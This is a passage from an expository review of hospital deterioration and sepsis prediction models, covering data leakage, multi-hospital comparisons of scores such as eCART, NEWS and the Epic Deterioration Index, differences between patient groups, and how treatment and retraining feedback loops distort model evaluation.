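Accuracy can also be inflated when records from one patient appear in both the training and the test data. This problem comes from how developers split the data, not from what clinicians suspected. The patient from earlier sections who moved to intensive care at hour 40 supplied 24 positive hourly examples. If developers put a random 80% of all hours into the training data, about 19 of those examples will be in the training data and five in the test data. Neighbouring hours are nearly identical, so a flexible model can classify the five correctly by memorising the 19. Repeat admissions cause a milder version of the problem, because a patient's age, weight and long-standing kidney disease may be recognisable from one stay to the next.

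The remedy is to put all of a patient's stays on the same side of the training-test split. This takes little effort, although the measured accuracy will usually fall. Dutta and colleagues trained and tested the ESM on different patients.

Keeping each patient's records in either the training or the test data doesn't prevent leakage from treatment, because a culture order predicts sepsis just as well in a patient the model has never seen. The simulations in *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for detecting leakage, assign each simulated person to only one part of the data, then add other leaks, such as a blood marker's value from a later time. In some runs the outcome is random, so any accuracy better than guessing must come from the leak.

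## Accuracy across models, hospitals and patient groups

Studies that each test one score are a poor basis for choosing between scores, because their results also depend on the event being predicted, the unit of counting and the mix of patients. To choose a score, a hospital needs studies that run several scores on the same patients.

### Six scores on the same wards at Yale

Edelson and colleagues compared six scores on the wards of the seven Yale New Haven hospitals between March 2019 and November 2023. eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index (EDI) are commercial. The 2012 version of NEWS, the 2017 version (NEWS2) and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) are public points tables.

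The EDI updated most often, so the team carried the latest value of every other score forward to the time of each EDI score. They then picked one random moment from each of the 362,926 stays, tested how well the scores at that moment predicted a ward death or a transfer to intensive care in the next 24 hours, and repeated this 100 times. This keeps frequent updates from giving a score an advantage and longer stays from counting for more.

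Each score also had a moderate threshold, set to match the sensitivity of NEWS at 5 points as closely as possible, and a high threshold, set to match the specificity of NEWS at 7 in the same way. The last two columns of the table are based on whole stays, and the others on random moments.

| Score | AUROC | PPV, moderate threshold | PPV, high threshold | Deteriorations found, high threshold | Median lead time, high threshold |
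|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 65.4% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 47.5% | 0 hours |
| EDI | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 64.9% | 5 hours |

eCART's advantage is easiest to see in the number of alerts. At the moderate threshold it found 66 fewer deteriorations than NEWS (13,989 against 14,055), but it sent alerts in 41,540 fewer stays. Edelson and colleagues give some of the credit to its trend inputs, which probably reduce false alarms from long-standing, stable problems such as atrial fibrillation.

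Despite its simplicity, NEWS ranked patients as well as the Rothman Index and better than the EDI. The EDI's main weakness at the high threshold was that it missed patients who deteriorated. Counted by hospital stay, 23.6% of its alerts were correct, compared with 21.8% for NEWS, but it found 2,271 fewer deteriorations than NEWS.

The team gave every missed deterioration a lead time of 0, so the lead times partly repeat the information in the previous column. The Rothman Index missed more than half of the deteriorations, so its median lead time was 0 regardless of how early its alerts came. At the moderate threshold, where all the scores found more patients, median lead times ranged from 20 to 31 hours. eCART's median was 22 hours, shorter than the 31 hours for both NEWS and the EDI.

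Two of the researchers, Edelson and Churpek, hold a patent on eCART, the winning score, and receive royalties from it. Edelson also owns part of AgileMD, the company that sells it. The study design has no obvious bias towards eCART, but eCART could have benefited from being calculated afterwards from the finished records, as the points tables also were. The EDI and the Rothman Index had run live, using only the data that had arrived by then. Staff could also see these two scores, so if a high EDI led to treatment that prevented a transfer, the EDI would be counted as wrong. However, results were similar at the four hospitals where nurses on the rapid response teams received mobile alerts and at the other three.

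eCART's lead over NEWS was almost the same as in its own validation study, at 0.066 compared with 0.068, although both scores had AUROCs about 0.06 higher at Yale. Sampling one moment per stay probably explains part of that rise. The two studies share authors, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The order of NEWS and the EDI is less settled. In studies at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University, the EDI appeared to do better than NEWS. The Vanderbilt study counted calls to the rapid response team as deterioration, which would favour the EDI if staff made some of those calls because they had seen a high EDI.

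### Deaths within 24 hours at 15 Danish hospitals

A Danish study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, found much less to gain from a complex model. It covered 2,080,765 hospital encounters between 2018 and 2023, and the outcome was death within 24 hours. The preprint, *Complex models, marginal benefits*, used a slightly larger set of admissions and gives these AUROCs:

| Score | Inputs | AUROC |
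|---|---|---|
| XGB-EWS (boosted trees) | Vital signs, age, sex, laboratory results, medical history | 0.932 |
| DEWS | NEWS without blood pressure and temperature, plus age and sex | 0.908 |
| NEWS | Standard table | 0.902 |
| NEWS-Light | NEWS without blood pressure and temperature | 0.879 |

*AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) reports a study that judged early warning scores mainly by net benefit, which includes a penalty for false alerts. The boosted trees added only 1.9 correct identifications per 10,000 patients over NEWS, even at the risk threshold that favoured them most. The gain per 10,000 was 0.9 among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4 and 78.1 among those with 7 or more.

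Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex models for patients who are already unstable, but the low-risk group is so large that its small gain adds up. At Yale, 94% of the sampled moments had a NEWS below 5 and 1.8% had 7 or more. If Danish patients were similar, the low-risk group would contribute about 0.8 identifications per 10,000 patients overall and the high-risk group about 1.4. These figures are rough because each group's maximum may occur at a different threshold. In the high-risk group, the trees would mostly help staff decide whom to see first, because a NEWS of 7 already triggers an emergency response.

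The preprint also argues that hospitals could drop blood pressure and temperature from routine checks, which would save about three minutes per patient encounter, or 98.1 full-time posts a year. According to Yesil, leaving them out lost only 0.1 identifications per 10,000 in the low-risk group but 60.2 in the high-risk group. However, the researchers used the full NEWS, including blood pressure and temperature, to decide who was at low risk, so a ward that stopped measuring blood pressure could miss when a patient left that group.

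### Why the gains look so different

Much of the contrast between Yale and Denmark comes from how the studies express the gain. On roughly the same scale as the Danish results, eCART at its high threshold flagged about 200 of every 10,000 sampled moments at Yale, about 47 of them correctly. NEWS at 7 points flagged about 180, about 34 of them correctly. If a hospital accepts nine false alerts for each correct one, eCART's net benefit is about 11 per 10,000 higher than that of NEWS. This gain is about six times the Danish figure, although it sounds far more modest than a PPV that nearly doubles at the moderate threshold.

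The outcome being predicted probably explains much of the remaining difference. Net benefit can't exceed the event rate, which is the value a model would reach if it found every case with no false alarms. At Yale, deterioration followed about 110 of every 10,000 sampled moments. Death within 24 hours is presumably much rarer, which would lower the maximum net benefit for any model predicting it.

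Imminent death is also easier to predict from vital signs. At Yale, AUROCs were generally highest for death within 12 hours and lowest for deterioration within 48 hours. In the Danish data, NEWS had an AUROC of 0.902, which means that it ranked the survivor as higher risk in 9.8% of comparisons between a patient who died and one who survived. The tree-based model reduced this to 6.8%. At Yale, eCART reduced the corresponding figure from 17.1% to 10.5%. The two models removed fairly similar shares of the ranking errors, 31% and 39%.

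The models differ too. eCART relies heavily on trends and on the worst values of the past 24 hours, and the preprint's summary lists neither among XGB-EWS's inputs. The Danish researchers also weighted their data to account for treatment that might have prevented deaths. No study has run both models on the same patients, so the effect of each difference is unknown.

### One score in different hospitals

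The choice of hospital can matter as much as the choice of score. Edelson and colleagues give these AUROCs for the seven Yale hospitals, here in order of how often ward patients moved to intensive care:

| Hospital | Transfers to intensive care | Median age | EDI | NEWS | eCART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 5.5% | 73 | 0.727 | 0.784 | 0.866 |
| D | 5.1% | 72 | 0.773 | 0.798 | 0.871 |
| C | 4.5% | 66 | 0.784 | 0.796 | 0.881 |
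| G | 4.1% | 61 | 0.814 | 0.828 | 0.894 |
| A | 3.3% | 64 | 0.836 | 0.848 | 0.903 |
| E | 2.9% | 66 | 0.800 | 0.831 | 0.885 |
| B | 1.3% | 65 | 0.856 | 0.870 | 0.931 |

The EDI's AUROC varied by 0.129 between hospitals, more than the overall gap of 0.087 between the EDI and eCART. All three scores tended to do worse where more patients deteriorated. The mix of patients is a likely reason. The middle half of patients at hospital B were aged 39 to 81, so the hospital probably had many young patients with normal vital signs, and any score can rank them as lower risk than the sick ones. At hospital F the middle half were aged 61 to 83, and more of the patients who stayed stable may have looked ill.

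In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2023), Lyons, Hofford and colleagues found that the Epic Sepsis Model was less accurate at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The study covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022, according to Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. The three hospital characteristics are probably correlated, and nine hospitals are too few to separate their effects.

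Lyons and colleagues also suggest that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. Better ranking alone doesn't show this, because sepsis may be rarer at those hospitals, which would lower the PPV. For example, if 2% of patients at a small hospital have sepsis, a model with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a PPV of 11%. If 6% of patients at a cancer centre have sepsis, the PPV there is 17.5%, even with a lower sensitivity of 50% and a lower specificity of 85%.

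Even within one hospital, the signs of sepsis vary between departments. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that 95.1% of the clinical variables it examined were significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% were in intensive care. Lactate was the only variable associated with sepsis in all nine departments. Statistical significance also depends on the number of patients, so department size may explain part of the difference. But scores that assign fixed points to each sign also ranked patients less well in departments where those signs were less strongly associated with sepsis, while the performance of the machine-learning models varied less between departments.

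Hospitals' measurement habits affect both the inputs and the labels. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026) predicted circulatory failure, which they could label only if staff had measured lactate. In the American eICU data, 16% of patients had a usable label, and 17.8% of the labelled examples were positive. In Austrian data from Salzburg, 93% of patients had a usable label, and 3.9% of the labelled examples were positive. American staff seem to have tested mainly the patients who worried them. A model trained on eICU would therefore learn a base rate more than four times Salzburg's.

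Differences in treatment policy matter because the same treatment can indicate different degrees of illness at different hospitals. Londschien and colleagues give the example of vasopressors. These drugs raise blood pressure in every hospital, but their association with death depends on how ill patients must be before doctors prescribe them. A model trained at a hospital that reserves them for the sickest patients will overestimate the risk of many patients at a hospital that starts them early.

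### Anchor regression and the value of outside data

Londschien and colleagues tested a way to make models rely less on such local associations. They used nine intensive care databases from the United States, Europe and China, with about 400,000 patients. Their method, anchor regression, penalises a model whose errors are consistently too high or too low in particular hospitals. For a database with *n* examples, the training penalty is

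sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × n × (mean error)²

The model minimises the total over all training databases. At γ = 1 this is ordinary regression, and a higher γ puts more weight on consistency.

Suppose two hospitals supply 100 examples each. Model A has a mean squared error of 0.30 in both, but its predictions are on average 0.2 too high in one and 0.2 too low in the other. Model B has a mean squared error of 0.32 in both, and its errors average zero in each. At γ = 1, A has the lower total, 60 against 64. At γ = 4, A's total rises to 84 while B's stays at 64. The hope is that B has avoided associations that differ between hospitals and will predict more accurately in a new one.

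The researchers also built a version with boosted trees. They tested the methods on databases left out of training. When the trees predicted creatinine 24 hours ahead, the extra penalty reduced the mean squared error by about 1% in four of the databases and by about 3% at a Chinese children's hospital, whose data differed most from the rest.

Because these gains look trivial, the team also calculated how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally accurate model of its own. For some databases, the extra penalty roughly doubled that number. But these gains were measured at well-chosen values of γ, which a new hospital would not know in advance. The usual method for setting γ, which leaves out one training database at a time, typically gave values between 1 and 4, which were too low for the most unfamiliar databases.

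The study is more useful for estimating how much local data an outside model can replace. For five of the six main databases, a model trained elsewhere was about as accurate as one trained on 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. An intensive care unit with 1,500 patients a year would therefore typically need one to ten years of its own data to match the outside model. For lactate and creatinine in the Chinese children's hospital, the outside model only matched one trained on about 100 local patients. Outside data stopped helping once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own.

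Until a hospital has enough data of its own, adapting an outside model is usually best. For the boosted trees, Londschien and colleagues kept each tree's branching rules and used local patients' data to update the values at the ends of its branches, which takes fewer patients than learning new rules. With very few local patients, the outside model worked better unchanged.

Londschien and colleagues cite a finding from ICareFM, the foundation model for intensive care, that quadrupling the outside data improves accuracy about as much as doubling the local data. They also cite a finding that ICareFM without adaptation is as useful as data from several thousand local patients. The figure in the later Stuttgart test was much higher, at 60,000 stays, but the developers had adapted that model to the hospital.

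### Age, sex, race and language

Patient groups within a hospital can differ as much as hospitals do. Comparing their positive predictive values (PPVs) can mislead, because a group in which deterioration is rarer will have a lower PPV even if the score works equally well for it. *FAMEWS* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2024), a tool for auditing intensive care alarms, corrects for this by recalculating PPV as if the event were equally common in every group. The uncorrected PPV still matters because it measures how many false alerts each group gets for every correct one.

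The tool also compares how far ahead of an event the first correct alarm comes in each group. An alarm system could detect 90% of events in each of two groups but give one group only half as much warning. The tool can also group patients by medical features, such as the reason for admission, which can matter more than demographics. For example, circEWS alarms were much less precise for neurosurgical patients than for all other patients.

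The tool's significance tests can make even a small chance difference appear significant, because they treat 100 random resamples of the same patients as separate observations. The size of the difference is a safer guide.

The evidence is strongest for age. *Development and External Validation of the International Early Warning Score* added age and sex to NEWS, using data from 95,553 emergency patients at three Dutch hospitals, and tested the new score on the Danish patients that Nissen and colleagues had studied. NEWS underestimated the risk of death in older patients and overestimated it in the youngest. The new score reduced both errors and had a higher net benefit than NEWS in all three age bands. Similarly, in the Danish ward study, adding age and sex to the shortened NEWS raised its AUROC from 0.879 to 0.908, more than restoring blood pressure and temperature did.

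Chronic illness explains some of the effect of age. *One Score Fits All?*, a review of early warning scores in older adults, describes a 2015 study of deaths within seven days of arrival in an emergency department. Adjusting for other illnesses reduced the excess risk among patients aged 60 to 79, but the excess remained significant among those over 80. Frailty, which vital signs don't measure, is one possible reason for the remaining risk.

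Because these scores add both age and sex, their results don't show how much sex alone contributes. A score that includes sex could also be better calibrated overall without being equally accurate for men and women.

Even very large studies may include too few patients from smaller racial groups to measure a model's accuracy precisely. The Yale data contain 61,093 stays by Black patients, enough for a precise comparison with the 250,866 by white patients, but Edelson and colleagues report AUROCs by hospital and outcome, not by race. Only 1,184 stays were by American Indian or Alaska Native patients. If patients deteriorated in 4.6% of these stays, as in the whole population, there would be about 54 events. An AUROC of 0.83 would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.76 to 0.90, too wide to rule out a difference as large as the one between NEWS and eCART.

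The differences between the hospitals can't show how accuracy varies by race. The EDI did worst at hospital F, where 95% of patients were white, but those patients were also the oldest and the most likely to need intensive care. Pulse oximeter errors in people with darker skin are another reason to test accuracy by race.

Language gets even less attention. The Yale study's table of patient characteristics includes age, sex, race and illnesses but not language. Language could plausibly affect a patient's NEWS2 score, which includes points for new confusion, because a nurse may find confusion harder to recognise in a patient who speaks another language. Notes and nursing assessments could have the same weakness. A hospital that records whether patients need an interpreter could check this by comparing sensitivity and lead time between patients who need one and those who don't.

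### Evidence from India and China

Most of the evidence on deterioration scores comes from rich countries, where monitors and laboratory tests are plentiful. Devadiga, Singh and colleagues, in *Generalizing intensive care AI across time scales in resource-limited settings* (2026), tested whether a model would still work with less frequent monitoring. They used ten years of data from an eight-bed children's intensive care unit in New Delhi, where monitors recorded vital signs every 15 seconds. They pretrained a network on values taken five minutes apart, then applied it without retraining to values taken 10 to 60 minutes apart.

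The model predicted shock eight hours ahead with an AUROC of 0.87 in these children, and its AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 across the different intervals. This is encouraging for hospitals that chart vital signs once an hour, but the test was easier than predicting from real hourly charts. Each hourly value was the median of up to 240 readings, so it was much less noisy than a single reading by a nurse. Shock was also defined as a ratio of heart rate to blood pressure, and both were among the model's inputs.

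The anchor regression study included two Chinese databases, one from the children's hospital and one of patients with suspected infection. Both contained very few usable readings of mean arterial pressure, which the team needed to define circulatory failure. The poor transfer to the children's hospital can't be attributed to the country, because the patients' age and the available measurements also differed. Neither study shows how well a score works on adult wards in poorer countries, where one that needs few measurements could be most useful.

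### Models and clinicians' own predictions

A score can do well in all these comparisons and still add little to what staff already know. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* argues that a score must offer insight beyond what is already clinically evident. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether any of their six scores offers such insight. The most direct test is to ask clinicians for their own predictions and compare them with the score's.

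*A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with clinicians on a small scale. The model combines electrocardiograms with vital signs, laboratory results and other data from MIMIC-IV. Four clinicians with intensive care experience received the same information for 20 randomly chosen cases and predicted whether each patient would die in hospital, need vasopressors, need a ventilator or have kidney dysfunction. The researchers plotted each clinician's sensitivity and specificity on each task against the model's ROC curve, which gave 16 comparisons.

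| Clinician's position | Without the model's predictions | With the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the model's curve | 2 | 6 |
| About the same | 5 | 5 |
| Worse than the model's curve | 9 | 5 |

When the clinicians used the model, their Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) rose by 12% on average. Some of that gain may have come because they were looking at the cases a second time.

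Twenty cases are too few for firm conclusions. About 15% of the patients in the full dataset died in hospital, so the sample probably contained about three deaths, and missing one would lower a clinician's sensitivity by 33 percentage points. The clinicians also worked from data alone, without seeing the patient, talking to the nurse or knowing the current drugs, so they might do better at the bedside. Two of the four outcomes were treatment decisions, which also depend on local practice. The model has not been tested outside the Boston hospital that supplied its data.

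ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports on an emergency department trial that compared a machine-learning score, RISKINDEX, with the judgement of the treating clinicians. RISKINDEX had an AUROC of 0.84, at least as high as that of the clinicians' intuition and higher than those of the standard scores in the trial. But clinicians changed the treatment plan for only 1 of the 644 patients in the intervention group, possibly because the score mostly agreed with what they already thought, or because a general estimate of risk did not help them decide which treatment to change.

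## How treatment changes the outcomes models learn from and are judged by

RISKINDEX hardly changed anyone's treatment, so its predictions could have had little effect on the outcomes used to test them. When a score does lead clinicians to treat patients differently, it changes the outcomes it predicts. Ordinary care also changes these outcomes, long before a hospital installs a model.

Suppose 100 ward patients are breathing very fast, and 40 of them would need intensive care within a day without prompt treatment. Staff treat them promptly, and only 10 end up in intensive care. A model trained on these records learns that such patients have a 10% risk. That forecast is correct if the ward keeps treating them the same way, but it is dangerously low if a doctor takes it as a reason to wait, because the risk without prompt treatment is 40%.

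### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, a mid-1990s research project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One program, which learned readable rules, produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Treating them at home because of their low predicted risk would have deprived them of the intensive care that had lowered it.

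Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients because, although it had also learned that asthma was protective, they could see that weight and change it. They could have corrected the networks for asthma too, but they could not tell which other groups the networks had wrongly rated as safe.

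Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died. They used an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each input and extra terms for a few pairs of inputs. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly above a random forest's 0.846, so on these data the readable model was no less accurate. The curves again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these two other results have the same explanation as the one for asthma.

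An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting the term gives patients with asthma the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients, which may still be too low. The decision was whether to send patients home, but the data describe patients treated in hospital, so they can't supply the right value.

### Steps in the risk curve

Treatment can visibly change recorded outcomes even when nobody suspects a particular diagnosis. A patient's underlying risk usually rises smoothly as a measurement gets worse, but staff often start treatment at a round number. Suppose the risk of death without treatment rises by 2 percentage points for each unit of blood sodium above 140, staff treat patients from 150 upwards, and treatment halves the risk. The observed death rate would then drop abruptly at 150.

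| Sodium (mEq/L) | Risk without treatment | Treated | Risk in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 12% | No | 12% |
| 149 | 18% | No | 18% |
| 151 | 22% | Yes | 11% |
| 155 | 30% | Yes | 15% |

A model trained on these records would rate a sodium of 155 as safer than 149.

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) searched for such steps and reversals in American pneumonia records from the late 1980s and in three successive versions of MIMIC, the Boston intensive care database. In all three versions of MIMIC, the risk of death began to fall once sodium passed 150, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. In the newest version, staff also gave more water and electrolytes at these high levels.

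Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, showed a similar reversal. In the newest data, the risk of death was highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply at higher values. The use of continuous dialysis jumped at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. The reversal was stronger than in the previous version of the database, perhaps because treatment had improved. By contrast, the jumps in the risk of death at ages 50, 55 and 60 in the oldest data became smoother over time, although one at 80 remained.

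Lengerich and colleagues suggest that patients with moderately raised creatinine might benefit from the treatment that sicker patients already get. The curves alone are weak evidence for this, because the two groups differ in more than treatment. A patient on long-term dialysis can have a creatinine of 7 on an ordinary day, whereas a rise from 1 to 4 within two days means the kidneys have just failed. Some apparent steps may also come from sparse data, and the researchers say that only prospective studies could establish the cause. The cause matters less for prediction, since any accurate model trained on these records will learn the reversals. Boosted trees are particularly good at reproducing sudden jumps.

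### Risk under current care and risk without treatment

A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient wants to know the risk with treatment and the risk without it. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* that most models estimate neither. A model that ignores treatment estimates the risk under current care, meaning the care that similar patients received in the training data.

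Adding treatment to the inputs doesn't solve the problem. PREDICT, a model built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the five-year risk of heart disease and stroke. For one 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes drugs for high blood pressure, it gives a risk of 15%. If the input is changed to say she doesn't take the drugs, the predicted risk falls to 11%. Stopping the drugs would not make her safer. The prediction falls because people who take them are more likely to have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk but isn't in the model. A ward model that includes antibiotics or vasopressors would mislead in the same way if a doctor used it to compare treating with not treating.

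Training only on untreated patients has much the same weakness, because doctors had reasons for leaving them untreated. Training only on treated patients fails too. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

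Predicting risk under current care is easier to justify when an alert can only prompt extra attention. If staff already recognise and treat a problem well, an alert would add little, and a low score does no harm as long as nobody reduces the patient's care. This reasoning fails once a hospital also uses the score to decide who can leave intensive care or who needs fewer checks.

### Weighting by the probability of treatment

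Researchers can try to estimate patients' risk without treatment by giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones. They first estimate each patient's probability of treatment from the record, then weight each untreated patient by 1 divided by the probability of remaining untreated. If doctors treat 80 of 100 patients with high lactate and 20 of 100 with normal lactate, each untreated patient gets a weight of 5 in the high-lactate group and 1.25 in the normal group.

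| | High lactate | Normal lactate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated patients | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Of these, deteriorated | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Weight of each untreated patient | 5 | 1.25 | |
| Weighted patients | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Weighted deteriorations | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The untreated patients had a risk of only 16%, mostly because few of them had high lactate. Weighting raises the estimate to 50 in 200, or 25%. This is the risk all 200 patients would have had without treatment, provided that treated and untreated patients with the same lactate were otherwise alike.

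That assumption, known as no unmeasured confounding, is hard to believe on a ward. Doctors may have treated the patients who looked grey and left the others untreated, and the chart may not record how patients looked. If the treated patients with high lactate would have had a risk of 60% without treatment, instead of 40%, the true overall figure would be 33%, and nothing in the records would reveal the error. *Complex models, marginal benefits*, the Danish study that found little gain over NEWS, used weights of this kind, so its results depend partly on this assumption.

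The method also needs some untreated patients of every kind. If doctors treat 99 of 100 patients in shock, the one untreated patient has a weight of 100 and can greatly change the result. Treatment in hospital changes from hour to hour. Fluids given at noon may lower the patient's lactate level at two, and that level then influences whether the doctor gives a vasopressor at three. Researchers therefore need to know when each treatment started and stopped, and must calculate a new weight for each treatment decision.

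Predicting a patient's risk without treatment also requires a definition of "without treatment". Few hospital patients receive no treatment at all, so a usable target might be the risk of shock if staff give no antibiotics in the next six hours. With data from randomised trials, researchers don't have to guess why doctors treated some patients and not others, but many trials are too small or enrol too narrow a range of patients to support a model for a whole hospital.

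### When alerts prevent the events they predict

Once a model is in use, its alerts also lead to treatment. Suppose it scores 1,000 patients and flags 100, each with a predicted risk of 30%. Without alerts, 30 of the flagged patients would deteriorate, along with 20 of the 900 unflagged patients. With alerts, prompt treatment halves the number of flagged patients who deteriorate, from 30 to 15.

| | Before alerts | With alerts |
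|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| PPV | 30% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| Specificity | 92.6% | 91.2% |
| Unflagged patients who stay stable | 97.8% | 97.8% |

Most of the model's measured results are worse, even though the model hasn't changed and 15 patients are better off. It also looks badly calibrated, because it predicted twice as many events as occurred among flagged patients, and a manager who saw only these figures might switch it off.

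Retraining on the new records could do more damage. The new model would learn that patients like the 100 have a risk of 15%. If the hospital sends alerts at a predicted risk of 20% or more, these patients would no longer trigger one. Staff would go back to treating them as they did before the alerts, and 30 in 100 would deteriorate again. The next retraining would restore the alerts. Mixing old and new records would make these changes smaller, but the predicted risk would depend on the proportions of the mixture and would not match either the risk with alerts or the risk without them.

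Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that the models paired with the most effective treatments may appear the least accurate after deployment.

### When a prediction makes itself come true

The feedback is reversed if staff withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can then harm patients and appear more accurate as a result.

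Their example is radiotherapy for cancer patients near the end of life. A hospital that used to treat everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it uses a model based on tumour growth rate and treats only those predicted to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to it, so the hospital now treats only the patients who don't benefit.

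With illustrative numbers for 100 patients in each group, the effect on survival at six months could be:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die, and the AUROC rises because the two groups now differ more. In simulations that did not assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

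Their proof covers a simple setting. The model divides patients into two groups by one yes-or-no feature. Before deployment, the hospital treated either everyone or no one, and afterwards it treats only one group. The mix of patients stays the same. Treatment therefore changes for only one of the groups, and a change in AUROC shows whether that group moved away from the other or towards it. What this means for patients depends on the old and new policies:

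| Policy before | Policy after | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat those with a good predicted outcome | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat those with a good predicted outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

Deterioration alerts most resemble the last row of the table, where a falling AUROC is a good sign. But before a ward installs alerts, its staff already treat many of the sickest patients, so the old policy was to treat some patients rather than everyone or no one. Real models also use many inputs, and the mix of patients changes with the seasons. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these complications to future work, and they don't recommend the table for evaluating new models.

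In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would have revealed the problem, because the model predicted 50% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 30% of those patients survived. Retraining would hide it, because the new model would correctly predict 30% under the new policy. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which this becomes a cycle. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital offers ECMO only at 10% or more. These patients go without it and die, so the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO later improved enough to save some such patients, the hospital's records would not show it, because none of them would receive ECMO.

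Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed the outcome it predicts. If a predicted risk of 30% was correct before the alerts and is still correct afterwards, 30 in 100 patients flagged at that risk deteriorated in both periods. Either staff treated these patients as before, or the change in treatment did not affect how many deteriorated.

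The conclusion that a model is useless for treatment decisions if it stays calibrated after launch goes too far. If a model led the hospital to stop radiotherapy only for patients who gained nothing from it, survival would stay the same and the model would stay calibrated, but those patients would avoid the side effects. With more than two groups of patients, a model could also help some patients and harm others who have the same score, leaving the average outcome for that score unchanged. Still, the result undermines the common practice of treating stable calibration after launch as proof of success.

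### How large the effect of retraining may be

Most estimates of the damage from retraining come from simulations, and they vary with how staff are assumed to respond to predictions. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated repeated updates using MIMIC-IV and found that the false positive rate keeps growing with further updates if clinicians accept every prediction as true.

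False positives can accumulate from one model to the next because they become labels. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients as having sepsis, and staff record sepsis in all of them. The next model learns to flag these patients and also wrongly flags 10% of the rest, for a total of 19%. After a third round, the total is 27%. This example assumes that staff trust the model completely, which is extreme. The assumption makes little sense for an outcome such as death, which staff don't record because a model predicted it. It is more plausible for sepsis, because an alert may prompt staff to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the label.

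Vaid and colleagues, whose study HealthDay (2023) summarises, used 130,000 intensive care admissions from two health systems to simulate the effect of alerts that prevent events, as in the worked example above. After one retraining, the specificity of a model for predicting death fell by 9 to 39% at a fixed sensitivity of 90%. If these are percentage points, a hospital would get 90 to 390 more false alerts for every 1,000 patients who survive.

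Using one model can also distort the data for another. A model for predicting death lost 8 to 15% of its specificity if developers built it after the hospital had started using a model for kidney injury. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28%, so installing a second model could make an existing one less accurate even if the hospital never retrains it.

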